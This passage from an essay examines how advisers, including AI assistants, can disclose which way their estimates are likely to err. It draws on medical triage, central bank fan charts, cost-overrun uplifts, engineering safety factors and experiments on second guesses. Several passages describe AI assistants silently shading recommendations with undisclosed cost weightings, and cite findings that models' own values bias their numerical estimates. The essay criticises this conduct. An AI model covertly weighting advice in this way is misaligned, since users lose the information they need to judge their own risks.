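Probabilities alone may be enough for the company. Its treasurer knows what the bank charges for a loan and what the cash would earn in an account, probably better than the assistant does. The woman, however, may not know what a night's delay does to an inflamed appendix, and she needs to know that to judge how bad a missed emergency would be. This is a medical fact rather than a value judgment, so an assistant that withholds it to stay neutral is withholding part of the expertise she asked for. She still decides how much she minds the risk compared with losing an evening.

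Silent shading works for users who share the assistant's priorities. Suppose 100 people with a 15% risk consider a missed emergency only twice as bad as a wasted evening, perhaps because the nearest hospital is three hours away. If they all follow the advice to go, 85 of them waste an evening. If they all stay home, 15 miss an emergency, which they consider as bad as 30 wasted evenings. For money, it isn't even clear which answer is safe. A reserve of $152,000 guards against a shortfall, but the company with the opposite costs, for which a surplus is the more expensive mistake, would lose about $2,110 on average by holding that much. At its best reserve of $66,000, it would lose about $620. None of these users could tell from the reply that the assistant had weighed the two mistakes differently than they would.

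An assistant that gives only a recommendation is still weighing the consequences, even if it calls the recommendation a best guess. Assuming it acts on its own probabilities, an assistant that tells the woman to stay at home when the chance of an emergency is 15% treats a missed emergency as less than about 5.7 times as bad as an unnecessary visit. One that sends people to hospital at 12% but keeps them at home at 8% treats a missed emergency as between about 7.3 and 11.5 times as bad. If it tells the company to set aside $125,000, it treats a dollar of shortfall as about twice as costly as a dollar of surplus. Yamin and colleagues used this kind of reasoning to infer how several models weigh one error against another by default, and found that the ratios varied widely.

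### Objections to stating the consequences

Some people will find it paternalistic for a machine to tell them what they could lose. Betz's defence of value-free advice starts from a similar concern, that people can't run their own lives if the findings they rely on are full of someone else's moral assumptions. But that concern applies most strongly to silent shading, which makes the decision for the user and hides the reason. An assistant that describes both mistakes can still steer people, for example by describing a burst appendix vividly and a night in a waiting room only briefly. It should therefore describe both in comparable terms, such as how likely each is and how long its effects would last.

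A more cynical objection is that the warnings will protect the company rather than the user. A company is more likely to be sued over a death at home than over a wasted evening, so it has a reason to exaggerate one side. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains the company's published rules for its models, lists preserving OpenAI's "license to operate" as one of the rules' three goals, although it also commits the company to putting users' benefit ahead of revenue. One way to detect self-protection is to check whether the warning ever changes. "See a doctor if you are concerned" at the end of every reply gives users no information about their own case. An assistant that was reporting honestly would sometimes say that an unnecessary visit was the more likely mistake, and that for most people going wasn't worth that risk.

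Warnings could also frighten people into bad choices. If 100 people each have a 1% chance of an emergency and a warning sends them all to hospital, about 99 of them will go unnecessarily. Going is a good choice only for someone who thinks a missed emergency is at least 99 times as bad as an unnecessary visit. The assistant could therefore warn people only when the warning might change a reasonable person's decision. Experiments would be needed to find out whether people panic at such warnings or learn to ignore them.

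"Six times as bad" may also sound more precise than anyone's feelings about appendicitis. The user only has to judge whether her own ratio is higher or lower, but the number is no more precise than the probability behind it. If the chance of an emergency could be anywhere from 10% to 20%, the break-even ratio could be from 9 to 4, and the assistant should give that range. A user who considers a missed emergency 20 times as bad can still decide easily, but the assistant should tell a user who puts it at about six that the decision is close.

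Finally, many users just want an answer. OpenAI seems to have noticed this, as its release notes for March 2026 describe an update to one of its models that reduces unnecessary caveats. An assistant can give the answer first and add the assumption in the same sentence: "I'd go tonight, because I'm assuming that a missed emergency would be much worse for you than a wasted evening." Yamin and colleagues similarly recommend that when nobody has specified the trade-off, the system should either ask or apply a clearly stated default that puts safety first. Jeffrey's warning about the strictest standard applies here too, since any default will be wrong for some users, but users can reject a default they can see.

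### Whose costs count

The discussion so far has considered only the consequences for the woman. Yamin and colleagues point out that a crowded city emergency department, a remote clinic, an anxious parent and a public-health payer could all reasonably want different trade-offs, and that no single trade-off is right for everybody.

Counting the harm to other people can favour either going to hospital or staying at home. With a cost ratio of 10 and a 15% risk, she should go if only the harm to her counts. If an unnecessary visit also harms the other patients in the queue as much as it harms her, the total harm of a false positive doubles, the threshold rises from about 9% to about 17%, and she should stay at home. But a missed emergency can burden the hospital too, for instance with a longer operation. If that adds the equivalent of four wasted evenings to the harm of a false negative, the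 threshold falls to 12.5% and she should go after all.

An assistant that a patient consults at home should, by default, base its advice on the consequences for her. She has asked about her own health, and if the assistant quietly gave weight to other patients waiting for care, it would be shading its answer towards someone else's interests. It also usually won't know how full the hospital is, so it is poorly placed to judge how her decision would affect them. *A (Consequence-Oriented) critique of the argument from inductive risk* argues similarly that taking concern for society seriously counts against having individual scientists weigh the social consequences of their work. The case for restraint may be stronger for an AI model, since one model can apply the same mistaken weighing to millions of people, whereas doctors who weigh consequences differently won't all make the same mistake.

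A hospital that runs its own triage system has a better claim to decide how much worse one kind of error is than the other, as hospitals already do in their protocols, but patients should be able to find out what it decided. Some harms fall on people outside the conversation, such as those who will later catch infections that antibiotics no longer cure. The assistant can mention these harms separately, so that the user knows which reasons concern her and which concern other people.

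### What OpenAI's published rules ask for

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version lists several ways to reduce the impact of a model's errors, including expressing uncertainty and giving users the information they need to make their own informed decisions (OpenAI, 2025). The passage doesn't mention the direction of an error or which mistake would do more harm. A model that replies "I am 85% confident this is not an emergency" has expressed uncertainty, but it is much less clear that it has given the woman the information she needs. A demanding reading of that phrase would therefore already require something close to reporting which way the model is likely to be wrong.

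*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists the rules in an earlier version of the spec with their levels of authority. "Express uncertainty" is only a guideline, one level below the rules against lying and factual errors. Guidelines come last in the order of authority that OpenAI announced in September 2025, below instructions from users and from the developers who build apps on its models. A developer who wanted confident answers could therefore presumably tell the model not to hedge. The blogger's list also includes a rule to provide information "without giving regulated advice", which in medicine and finance would push a model towards stating the facts and leaving the user to weigh them.

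OpenAI updated the Model Spec again on August 18, 2026, adding a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". A known tendency to underestimate how urgently patients need care would ordinarily count as a limit, but the release notes don't explain what the section requires. A short rule could address the problem directly by requiring the model to state which mistake it has assumed to be worse, and by roughly how much, when a recommendation depends on that assumption.

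## Track records of human forecasters and engineers who state a direction

Some institutions already report which way they are likely to be wrong, and a few have done so long enough for others to check those reports. Central banks have some of the longest records. They forecast inflation and growth several times a year and often add that the risks lie mostly on one side.

### How central banks state a direction

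For many years the Bank of England presented its inflation forecasts as fan charts, in which shaded bands spread out from a central line and darker bands mark more likely outcomes. Bank Underground's *Unknown measures* (2023) explains that a fan that widens only above the centre means the Bank sees more risk of inflation turning out higher than expected. In *How informative are central bank assessments of macroeconomic risks?* (2011), Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld report that the earliest lopsided forecast with numbers attached that they could find was the Bank's, from February 1996.

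The Bank built the shape by joining halves of two bell curves at a shared peak, or mode, which it used as its central forecast. Suppose the peak is at 2% inflation, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point for the lower half and 1.5 for the upper half. The chance that inflation exceeds 2% is then 1.5/(1 + 1.5), or 60%, and the mean is about 2.4%. The Bank measured the lopsidedness as the mean minus the mode, which is about 0.4 percentage points here.

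That number came largely from the judgment of the Bank's policymakers. In 1997, for example, several British building societies turned themselves into banks and gave their members windfall payments. The Bank's central view was that people would spend only a little of the money in the first year. It thought a higher amount was much more likely than a lower one, so it put an upside risk on its forecast of consumer spending.

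Each US Federal Reserve policymaker marks the risks to a projection as weighted to the upside, weighted to the downside or broadly balanced, without giving a number. Under the Fed's 2008 definition, which Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld quote, the rating describes whether the variable is more likely to end up above or below the policymaker's most likely outcome, not which error would do more damage.

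### Whether the warnings came true

Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld compared the stated risks with later inflation. They used the Bank of England's quarterly forecasts from early 1998 to mid-2010, which covered the current quarter through eight quarters ahead and gave them 42 to 50 forecasts at each distance. They also used 27 forecasts that Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, made between 1999 and 2006.

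For each forecast, they divided the mean minus the mode by the forecast's standard deviation. This gives about 0.3 in the example above, so if such warnings were accurate, inflation would on average come out about 0.3 standard deviations above the central forecast. A line fitted through many pairs of warnings and errors would have a slope of 1 if the warnings were accurate and 0 if they carried no information.

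The Bank of England's slopes ranged from −1.02 to 0.71. They were significantly different from 1 at every distance except eight quarters ahead, and most were not significantly different from 0. At four and five quarters ahead they were significantly negative, which would mean inflation tended to go the opposite way from the warning, but Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld didn't find that very plausible. The only encouraging slope, 0.71 at eight quarters, fell to −0.46 when they analysed that distance by itself.

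They also tested the direction of the warnings, ignoring their size. At eight quarters ahead, the Bank named a direction 28 times and was right half the time. At three quarters ahead, inflation exceeded the central forecast after 40% of the upward warnings and all of the downward ones.

The Swedish results were too uncertain to support any conclusion. Leaving out a single forecast moved one of the slopes from 0.27 to −1.06. Even the British sample is small, since telling a real 60% chance from a coin toss would take about 190 independent forecasts, or nearly 50 years of quarterly ones. But the size of the warnings gives a more sensitive test than direction alone, and the Bank did badly enough on that test to make the evidence against its warnings fairly convincing.

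One possible excuse is that the warnings prevented the errors. If a bank sees an upside risk to inflation and raises interest rates, inflation may never rise. Interest rates take time to affect inflation, so this should have weakened the link between warnings and errors mainly in forecasts that looked further ahead. Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld found no such pattern, although nine slopes are weak evidence. The Bank itself explained its errors from 1997 to 1999 more simply. Its policymakers had worried that sterling might fall sharply, and by the middle of 2000 it hadn't.

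Judgment has done better on at least one important occasion. *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy* (Adrian, Luciani and colleagues, 2026) reports that in December 2007, New York Fed staff put the chance that the US economy would shrink in 2008 at roughly 15%, while the average outside forecaster saw little downside risk. A severe recession followed. The New York Fed deals with Wall Street firms every day and supervises the largest banks, so its staff could see strains that weren't yet in the economic data. One recession can't show that 15% was the right figure, but the staff had a specific reason to worry more about downside risk than upside risk.

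The large upward skew in the Bank of England's inflation forecast in late 2022 also seems to have been in the right direction. Exante Data's *Who knew about the skew?* quotes a deputy governor who called it "historically large" and attributed it to worries that inflation would persist. The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) confirms that its medium-term inflation forecasts after 2022 were repeatedly too low. But by November 2022 inflation was already around 11% and had exceeded forecasts for more than a year, so the policymakers could have inferred the direction from their own recent errors.

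A fan chart can be useful even if the changes in its skew are not. In *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK*, Aikman, Bidder and colleagues (2025) found, in preliminary results, that the Bank's inflation fans were fairly well calibrated and its fans for economic growth less so. Past forecast errors largely determined the width of the fans, and a fan of the right width will contain about the right share of outcomes even if its skew provides very little information.

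### What the banks publish now

The Riksbank gave up lopsided fan charts in 2007 and turned to scenarios, which describe what would happen if a particular risk came true. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank of England's forecasting in 2024 and recommended that it drop its fan charts and develop scenarios. The Bank accepted all of his recommendations, according to MNI's *Bernanke Backs BOE Scenarios, Axing Fan Charts*.

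In April 2026, with a conflict in the Middle East making energy prices very hard to predict, the Bank of England published three scenarios and no central forecast. Taylor (2026), a member of the committee that sets UK interest rates, says in the speech *Central reservations* that the most severe scenario assumed energy prices at about the 95th percentile of what traders expected. Readers could tell from that scenario that the Bank was mainly worried about high inflation, but not how likely high inflation was. Adrian and colleagues make the same complaint about scenarios in general.

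Taylor accepts that the Bank sometimes got the skew wrong, but thinks the fan chart deserved more credit for showing lopsided risks at all, and suggests attaching probabilities to the scenarios. *Making scenarios add up*, by Bank of England staff, takes a step toward this. It checks the three scenarios against the inflation that businesses expected and finds that without the severe one, the set gave too little weight to high inflation.

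The Federal Reserve was still publishing policymakers' projections in mid-2026, and its July report to Congress included a box on forecast uncertainty (Federal Reserve, 2026). Saphir (2026), in *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path 'dot,' launches communications review*, reported that the Fed's new chair, Kevin Warsh, submitted no interest-rate projection in June and began a review of how the Fed communicates. Hoffman (2026), in *The Fed's forecasts keep missing, so it may stop making them*, thought Warsh was probably right that the chart of individual rate forecasts was more trouble than it was worth. If the Fed drops its projections altogether, the risk judgments attached to them will presumably disappear too.

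### Cost overruns and official uplifts

Planners of large projects can more easily say which way they are likely to be wrong, because most past projects have gone wrong in the same direction. In 2002, the planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg and colleagues reported that almost nine in ten of 258 transport projects had cost more than estimated. Rail projects exceeded their estimates by about 45% on average.

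Under the UK Treasury's guidance on optimism bias, officials raise a cost estimate by a percentage, called an uplift, based on earlier projects of the same type. For unusual civil-engineering works the starting uplift is 66%, and officials can lower it if they show they have dealt with the causes of past overruns.

In 2004, Flyvbjerg helped write more detailed guidance for the UK Department for Transport, which lets planners choose how much risk of a further overrun to accept. For rail, based on 46 past projects, an uplift of 40% leaves a 50% chance that the project will still cost more, and an uplift of 57% leaves a 20% chance. A planner who thought a pound of shortfall was four times as bad as a pound left over would choose 57%, by the same rule under which the company should hold the 80th percentile of its possible repair bills.

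The engineering firm Arup applied these figures to a tram line that Edinburgh was considering. The promoters' estimate was about £320 million, which already included £64 million for contingencies and optimism. Arup removed that allowance and applied the uplifts to the remaining £255 million or so, which gave about £357 million with the 40% uplift and £400 million with the 57% uplift. If Arup had added 57% to the full £320 million, it would have got about £502 million and counted some of the risk twice.

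Edinburgh never built that line as planned. It combined parts of two proposed lines into one with a budget of £545 million, then opened a shortened version in 2014 for £776 million, 42% over budget. This is only one project, but its budget was too low, which is the usual direction of error.

An uplift can also become less accurate once people know about it. A promoter who expects a reviewer to add 57% may trim the first estimate to compensate, and a contractor who knows that the budget contains a margin may find ways to spend it. The existing record then covers only estimates that people made before they knew about the uplift, so someone has to keep comparing estimates with outcomes after it is introduced.

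### Margins built into engineering figures

Structural engineers account for direction by choosing a value from the dangerous side of the distribution. Characteristic strengths, such as those for anchor bolts, are generally 5th percentiles. For loads, the danger is on the high side, so the characteristic value for wind or snow has only a 2% chance of being exceeded in any one year. Engineers then divide the strength by one safety factor and multiply the load by another.

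Suppose a type of bolt usually fails at about 12 kN and has a characteristic strength of 9 kN. Dividing that strength by a safety factor of 1.5 gives a design strength of 6 kN. If the characteristic load on each bolt is 4 kN, multiplying it by a safety factor of 1.5 gives a design load of 6 kN, so the bolt just passes. The bolt will rarely have to hold more than 4 kN, about a third of the load at which it usually fails.

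This works because the codes define every figure and engineers learn the definitions. It can go wrong when someone reads "6 kN" without knowing where it came from. A second engineer who takes it for the characteristic strength will divide by 1.5 again and get 4 kN. A ceiling with a total design load of 24 kN would then get six bolts instead of four. Nobody is hurt, but the client pays for two unnecessary bolts, and the actual margin is 2.25 instead of the 1.5 shown on paper.

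The opposite mistake is more dangerous. A builder who has heard that engineers always leave a large safety margin may decide that a 6 kN bolt can hold 10 kN. There is a margin, but the builder has to guess its size, and more than one bolt in twenty would fail at 10 kN. The 6 kN figure is also of little use to an investigator who wants to know why a ceiling fell, because it is a poor estimate of the load at which the bolts would actually have failed.

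A low estimate of strength is not always cautious. Engineers want a building's beams to bend before its columns do in an earthquake, because a failed column can bring down the floors above it. A beam that is stronger than expected can push more force into the columns than they were designed to carry. An engineer checking the columns therefore needs a high estimate of the beam's strength, and passing on the usual low figure as "the strength of the beam" would make the building less safe.

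An assistant that lowers a strength estimate or raises a cost estimate without saying so creates the same difficulties, and its users have no design code in which to look up the adjustment. It could avoid most of these difficulties by giving the typical value, the cautious value and the percentile that the cautious value represents.

### Rain forecasts

Weather forecasters have long stated probabilities, and some used to overstate low chances of rain. In *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), Nate Silver reported that when the Weather Channel, a US broadcaster, forecast a 20% chance of rain, it rained about 5% of the time. Forecasts from the government's National Weather Service were much closer to how often it rained. Meteorologists call overstating the chance of rain a wet bias.

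The broadcaster had a commercial reason to overstate the chance of rain. People who get soaked after a dry forecast blame the forecaster, but they soon forget carrying an umbrella on a dry day. Viewers who saw "20%" couldn't tell that the figure was too high.

This may have suited people who would otherwise have ignored small risks, but it misled anyone who used the probability properly. Suppose a family thinks a rained-out party is ten times as bad as one moved indoors needlessly. By the threshold formula, it should move the party when the chance of rain is above about 9%, so it moves when the forecast is 20%. Over 100 such days, 95 are dry. If a needless move counts as one unit of harm, moving every time causes 95 units, while staying outside would have caused 50, from five rained-out parties. The family does worse by moving because the forecaster raised the probability to allow for people's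 dislike of rain, which the family's threshold already included.

A wet bias is easy to find once someone counts, and the Weather Channel could then have corrected it by replacing 20% with 5%.

### Counting and judgment

The rail uplifts and the corrected rain forecasts are based on counts of past errors, while the tilt of the Bank of England's fan charts was based mainly on a committee's view of what might happen next. On this evidence, directions based on counts are more trustworthy, but they depend on the future resembling the past. Bank of England staff found that the Bank had overpredicted unemployment since 2015, an error that lasted long enough to be worth correcting. Its inflation errors, however, changed direction. Its medium-term forecasts were repeatedly too low after 2022, but Taylor describes a run from February 2025 to February 2026 in which inflation came in below the central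 forecast. Raising the 2025 forecasts to correct for the earlier errors would have made them worse.

Taylor blames part of the second run of errors on how the Bank made its forecasts. The Bank took the future path of interest rates from financial markets, and that path was higher than most people expected. With rates that high, the Bank could forecast inflation near its target only by assuming a recovery in spending, which never came. An analyst who understood this could have predicted the direction of the errors before there were any past errors to count. Judgment seems to be most useful when the forecaster can identify a mechanism like this, as the New York Fed's staff also could in 2007.

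A company that runs an AI assistant could count errors as the rail planners did if it can match enough of the assistant's answers with outcomes, though it would have to count again whenever it retrained the model. When the assistant reasons about which way one unusual case might go, it is closer to the committee. Users should know whether a stated direction comes from a count of past errors or from reasoning about the case, because "Estimates like this one have been too low in 70 of the last 100 cases" deserves more weight than "I think the risks are on the upside".

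The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the UK's fiscal forecaster, says in *Do you take a deliberately cautious view in your forecasts?* that it does not, and that it aims for an even chance of being too high or too low. Its fan charts show the size and spread of past official errors. Readers can add their own caution to its forecasts without worrying that the OBR has already done so, and they can check the claim by counting how many forecasts turned out too high and how many too low.

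It is much harder to learn from such records whether a stated direction helped anyone make better decisions. In *Does the ECB's monetary policy react to the balance of risks?*, Cour-Thimann and Jung found that the European Central Bank's statements about risks to price stability were the best predictor of its policy. The statements may therefore have helped investors anticipate what the bank would do, which can be useful even if the bank is wrong about inflation. An earlier study, cited by Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld, found that the Federal Reserve's risk statements had little effect on what markets expected.

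Neither study could show what the same investors would have done without the statements, and the cost records don't show what would have happened with a different budget. A city that budgets £400 million for a tram line instead of £255 million may avoid running out of money halfway through, or it may cancel a line that would have been worth building at either price.

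## Experiments in which people judge which way their own estimate is wrong

Most people who estimate something have no record of their past errors. They may still feel that a guess was a bit high or low, and psychologists have tested how accurate that feeling is.

### Asking "too high or too low?"

*The Psychology of Second Guesses* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2021) reports the most thorough test, a set of nine preregistered experiments with 8,465 people. In most of them, people estimated what percentage of survey participants had some taste or habit, such as preferring politics to sports. After finishing the list, they unexpectedly had to guess again and give a different answer to each question. Some, chosen at random, first had to say whether the true figure was higher or lower than their original guess, while the others just guessed again.

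Gaertig and Simmons studied how this question affected the average of each person's two guesses. That average is often slightly more accurate than the first guess, because some of the errors cancel. Psychologists call this the wisdom of the inner crowd, and Steegen et al. (2014) confirmed it in a preregistered replication in which participants did not have to judge which way their first guess was wrong.

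The table gives the results of the first five experiments. A second guess "moved the right way" if it was on the same side of the first guess as the truth, even if it overshot.

| What people estimated | Second guess moved the right way, without the direction question | With the question | Average beat the first guess, without the question | With the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tastes and habits, online | 55.2% | 49.6% | 51.1% | 46.5% |
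| Tastes and habits, in a laboratory | 61.7% | 53.7% | 55.2% | 49.1% |
| Tastes and habits, with varied bonus rules | 55.6% | 53.1% | 51.4% | 49.6% |
| Tastes and habits, with no bonus for accuracy | 52.0% | 48.6% | 47.3% | 45.6% |
| Winning margins in basketball | 64.1% | 57.4% | 54.8% | 50.4% |

People who had to choose a direction moved the right way less often in all five experiments, and each drop was statistically significant. The average of their guesses also beat their first guess less often in all five, but that drop was clearly significant in only three.

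These people would have done better to always move their guesses towards the midpoint of the scale (50%, or a tied game), because about three-quarters of their first guesses were too extreme. Yet those who had to choose a direction moved away from the midpoint 40% to 50% of the time, compared with 29% to 45% for those who just guessed again.

The rule works only because most of these questions had true answers near the midpoint. Gaertig and Simmons therefore ran another experiment with 1,280 people, in which about half the questions were moderate, with true answers between 30% and 70%, and the rest were extreme, with answers below 20% or above 80%. For the moderate questions, asking for a direction again did harm, reducing how often the average beat the first guess from 50.9% to 47.9%. For the extreme questions, it raised the figure from 53.1% to 57.9%. Across all questions, the two effects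 nearly cancelled out. Gaertig and Simmons admit they were lucky. If their early experiments had used an even mix of questions, they would probably have concluded that asking for a direction made no difference.

Their explanation is that people answer an easier question than the one they were asked. Suppose someone guesses that 91% of participants own a television and is then asked whether the true figure is higher or lower. They think "Nearly everyone has a TV" and say "higher". That happens to be right, since 95% owned one. But the thought doesn't take their guess into account, and they would probably have said "higher" after guessing 97% too.

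The harm seems specific to judging one's own guess. In another experiment, some people had to say whether the true figure was above or below 50%, and their averages were as accurate as those of people who weren't asked about direction.

### Why guessing afresh can beat choosing a direction

Gaertig and Simmons illustrate the problem with an imaginary participant called Sally, who estimates what percentage of people prefer psychology to economics. The true answer is 55%, and Sally's guesses vary around it in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Her first guess is 62%.

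If Sally guesses again as though for the first time, her new guess comes from the same bell curve, centred on 55%. It will probably be below her first guess of 62%, because most of her guesses are. The average of the two guesses beats the first one if the new guess is between 34% and 62%, and Sally doesn't have to know that 62% was too high. Gaertig and Simmons call this process resampling and put the probability that it improves on her first guess at 0.64.

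Now suppose Sally has to say whether 62% was too high or too low. She chose 62% because it seemed the best answer, so she may have no idea, and she picks a direction at random. Her new guess now comes from a bell curve centred on 62% instead of 55%. Half the time it moves away from the truth, and sometimes it moves the right way but much too far. With this choice process, the probability that the average improves on her first guess falls to 0.44. (For a first guess of exactly 62%, the same assumptions give about 0.74 and 0.50, so the published figures presumably cover the whole range of first guesses Sally might make. Choosing at random is worse either way.)

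People fit neither process exactly. If everyone who wasn't asked the direction question had guessed afresh, their first and second guesses would have been equally accurate. In five of the nine experiments, their first guesses were significantly more accurate, and in one they were significantly less accurate. Gaertig and Simmons suspect that some people ask themselves the direction question without prompting.

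### Giving reasons before a direction

An earlier experiment seems to support the opposite conclusion. Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, proposed a procedure called dialectical bootstrapping, in which people assume that their first estimate is wrong, think of a few reasons why, consider whether those reasons imply that it was too high or too low, and then estimate again. According to Bownds (2009), in *How to enhance the wisdom of one*, they tried it on 101 students in Basel, who estimated the dates of 40 historical events. A summary by the British Psychological Society reports that the average of the two guesses was 4.1% more accurate than the first guess for students who followed these instructions, compared with 0.3% for students who simply guessed twice.

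Both sets of results can be right, because the experiments made different comparisons. Herzog and Hertwig compared their whole set of instructions with simply guessing again. Gaertig and Simmons required a different second guess from everyone and added only the question about direction. The improvement in Basel may have come from thinking of reasons the first guess was wrong. A student who dates a treaty to 1805 and then remembers that it ended a war that began in 1812 has good reason to choose a later date, but someone who only has to tick "higher" or "lower" may have none. The Basel instructions also didn't make students record a direction, so those with no view could ignore that step. Neither experiment tested the full instructions without the direction step, which would show whether that step helps, harms or makes no difference.

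The studies also differed in their questions and measures. A historical date has no obvious midpoint, and Gaertig and Simmons say it is hard to predict what effect their question would have in such cases. They counted how often the average was closer than the first guess, whereas the Basel figures show how much accuracy improved. An average that is closer less than half the time can still reduce the typical error if the gains in accuracy are larger than the losses.

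The instructions may also not have helped at all. In a critique, *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement*, White and Antonakis suggest that people may sometimes sense that they can't improve on their first answer, and so repeat it unless told to change it. Averaging two identical answers gains nothing. When White and Antonakis used accuracy measures that repeated answers don't affect, the advantage of the special instructions disappeared. Herzog and Hertwig (2013) defended the method in a reply. If the critics are right, the Basel experiment gives no reason to think that people can work out which way they erred.

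People may still know a little about their own errors. In a later review, *Harnessing the wisdom of the inner crowd*, Herzog and Hertwig report that people who choose between their two guesses tend to pick the more accurate one, but not reliably enough to beat someone who always takes the average.

### When people can sense the direction

People do better when they can compare their answer with what they were trying to match. In *Are you early or late?*, participants watched a blue square stay on a screen for 1.5 to 6 seconds, then tried to reproduce that time by pressing a key once to start and again to stop. Afterwards they said whether their interval had been shorter or longer than the original.

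Participants had a modest ability to tell which way they were wrong. In *Psychophysical dissection of temporal error monitoring*, Öztel and Balcı (2025) reanalysed data from 76 participants and found that the odds of answering "longer" rose by a factor of about 2.4 for every extra second. If someone were equally likely to give either answer when their timing was perfect, stopping half a second late would raise their chance of answering "longer" from 50% to only about 61%.

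Öztel and Balcı also used data from an experiment in which people watched another participant produce an interval and then judged it. These observers sensed the direction of the other person's errors better than that of their own. This suggests that the ability depends less on insight into one's own mind than on comparing two intervals the person has just experienced. Extra sensory information also seems to help. *Auditory Feedback Assists Post hoc Error Correction of Temporal Reproduction* found that sound helped people correct their errors afterwards when they reproduced intervals of less than a second.

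Even in timing, the evidence is mixed. Desai, Bader and Wiener (2025), in *Awareness of both global uncertainty and feedback in human time estimation*, cite other studies in which people could tell that they had made an error but not in which direction. In their own experiment, 37 people sometimes got a second attempt at an interval after learning only whether the first was on target. The second attempts were more accurate, but participants also saw the original interval again, so they may have improved without knowing the direction of their first error. In *The effect of feedback on temporal error monitoring and timing behavior* (2019), people overestimated the intervals they had produced unless they learned after each attempt whether they had stopped too early or too late. Learning only the size of the error didn't remove that bias.

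An adviser who estimates a repair bill has neither advantage, because there is no bill yet to compare with the estimate and the adviser may never hear what the repair cost. Similarly, an adviser on stomach pain may never learn whether the patient had appendicitis.

Feedback can improve an adviser's estimates without giving the adviser any sense of the errors that remain. In *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected* (Fiechter and Kornell, 2021), people saw between 50 and 100 asterisks for two seconds and guessed how many there were. Twelve practice trials with corrective feedback cut the squared error of their first guesses to about a fifth. The average of a great many guesses from one person would typically still have been off by about 30% without practice and about 14% with it. After practice, each person's guesses varied so little that averaging them no longer helped.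 Asking an adviser the same question repeatedly therefore shows how much the answers vary, but not the bias they share.

### Questioning an adviser, human or AI

An adviser who has to answer "too high or too low?" will pick one even with no knowledge to base it on. The woman with stomach pain might ask her adviser which way the 15% chance of an emergency is likely to be wrong. An adviser who reasons like the participants who thought about televisions will think "emergencies are rare" and answer "too high". She may then stay at home because of a thought that was probably already factored into the 15%. As with forecasters' warnings, she should give the answer more weight if the adviser gives a specific reason or has a good record. It would also help to let the adviser say "I can't tell".

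None of these experiments involved AI models, which may behave differently. People remember their first guess, but a user can ask a model the same question in a new conversation, without its earlier answer, which is close to the fresh guess that worked well for Sally. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), which compared how people and language models revise their answers, describes a model's self-revision within a single conversation as generating a new answer conditioned on the old one. Depending on the task and the model, the greater difficulty was either spotting which answers needed revising or producing better ones.

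A model that reconsiders its estimate may move it in the wrong direction, as many of Gaertig and Simmons's participants did. *Value Leakage* (2026) examined how models' own values bias their numerical estimates, and traced each estimate the models considered while reasoning. In every model, the first estimate was less biased than the final answer.

*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) seems to be the closest test of the elicitation method itself. Jhang asked models for several estimates in one reply, each with a weight for how likely it was to be right. In one example, a model gave a probability of 2% when asked directly. In a separate reply, it gave five estimates between 0.5% and 5%, with a weighted average of 1.925%. On problems with a known correct probability, asking for weights as well as estimates raised the average error by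 2.75 percentage points, so requests that sound as if they should make a model think harder can make its answers worse.

Jhang didn't ask the models whether an earlier estimate was too high or too low. That experiment would be easy to run on questions with known answers. The questions would need to cover both moderate and extreme quantities, because a model that always answered "higher" for large quantities and "lower" for small ones could score well on one set of questions and no better than chance on another.

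## Experiments on how people use lopsided ranges and warnings about consequences

Users may misread or ignore a report of which way an adviser is likely to be wrong, even if the report is accurate. Most of the relevant experiments involve weather forecasts, bus times or medical wording. The few that involve AI have mostly tested statements of confidence or error rates rather than complete reports of the likely direction of error.

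### Choosing with a range instead of a single number

Leaving too early for a bus wastes a few minutes, but leaving too late can waste half an hour. In *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018) used this choice to test whether people decide better when they can see how uncertain a forecast is. They had 408 people in the United States each decide up to 40 times when to go to the stop. Participants gained and lost coins that counted towards a cash bonus. In one scenario, they gained 8 coins for each minute at home watching television and 14 for each minute at brunch, and lost 14 for each minute at the stop. Arriving a minute too early therefore cost 22 coins. Just missing the bus and waiting 15 minutes for another cost 420, half for the wait and half for the lost brunch.

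Some participants saw only one predicted arrival time. Others saw a range, a curve, a sentence or a quantile dotplot, which shows a forecast as a small number of equally likely outcomes. In a plot with 20 dots, each dot stands for a 5% chance. For the first anchor bolt, 2 dots would lie below 6 kN, 8 between 6 and 10, 8 between 10 and 11, and 2 above 11. A builder who wanted to hang 8 kN could count about 6 dots below 8 kN, which means a 30% chance of failure. The second bolt would have fewer than 2 dots below 8 kN.

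By the end of the task, people who saw 50-dot plots made choices worth an average of 97% of the best possible payoff. That was about 5 percentage points more than people who saw a single time, give or take about 3 points. Their choices were also more consistent. The statistical model that Fernandes and colleagues fitted predicted that more than 95% of final decisions with 50 dots would earn at least 80% of the best payoff. With a single time, or a plain bar marking the likely range, some would earn less than 70%.

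The sentences came closest to an error-direction report. One version gave a time and said that the bus had about an 85% chance of arriving then or later, so a rider who turned up at that time had a 15% chance of missing it. Riders with this sentence did little better than those with no uncertainty information, although versions that used 60% or 99% worked almost as well as 20 dots. Fernandes and colleagues think this is because a sentence gives only one quantile, which may not suit what the rider stands to lose. People may also have read 85% and 99% as the same "high chance". That is a practical reason to state several quantiles instead of one.

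In pilot runs, the app also displayed a note saying how late each bus was running against its timetable. The forecast already allowed for this delay, but some riders treated the note as a further sign of uncertainty and so counted the same risk twice. The researchers therefore removed the note.

Participants in the bus experiment made 40 choices and learned the outcome after each one, and those with the best displays improved by about 5 percentage points over the task. Someone asking an assistant about stomach pain doesn't get that practice. The single-number group also had an unusual advantage. *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (2023) points out that each forecast in the experiment had a different average, so a perfect reasoner could have worked out the whole distribution from that one number. The dots helped because they made the information easier to use. Outside the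 laboratory, a single number usually leaves that information out, so adding it could help more.

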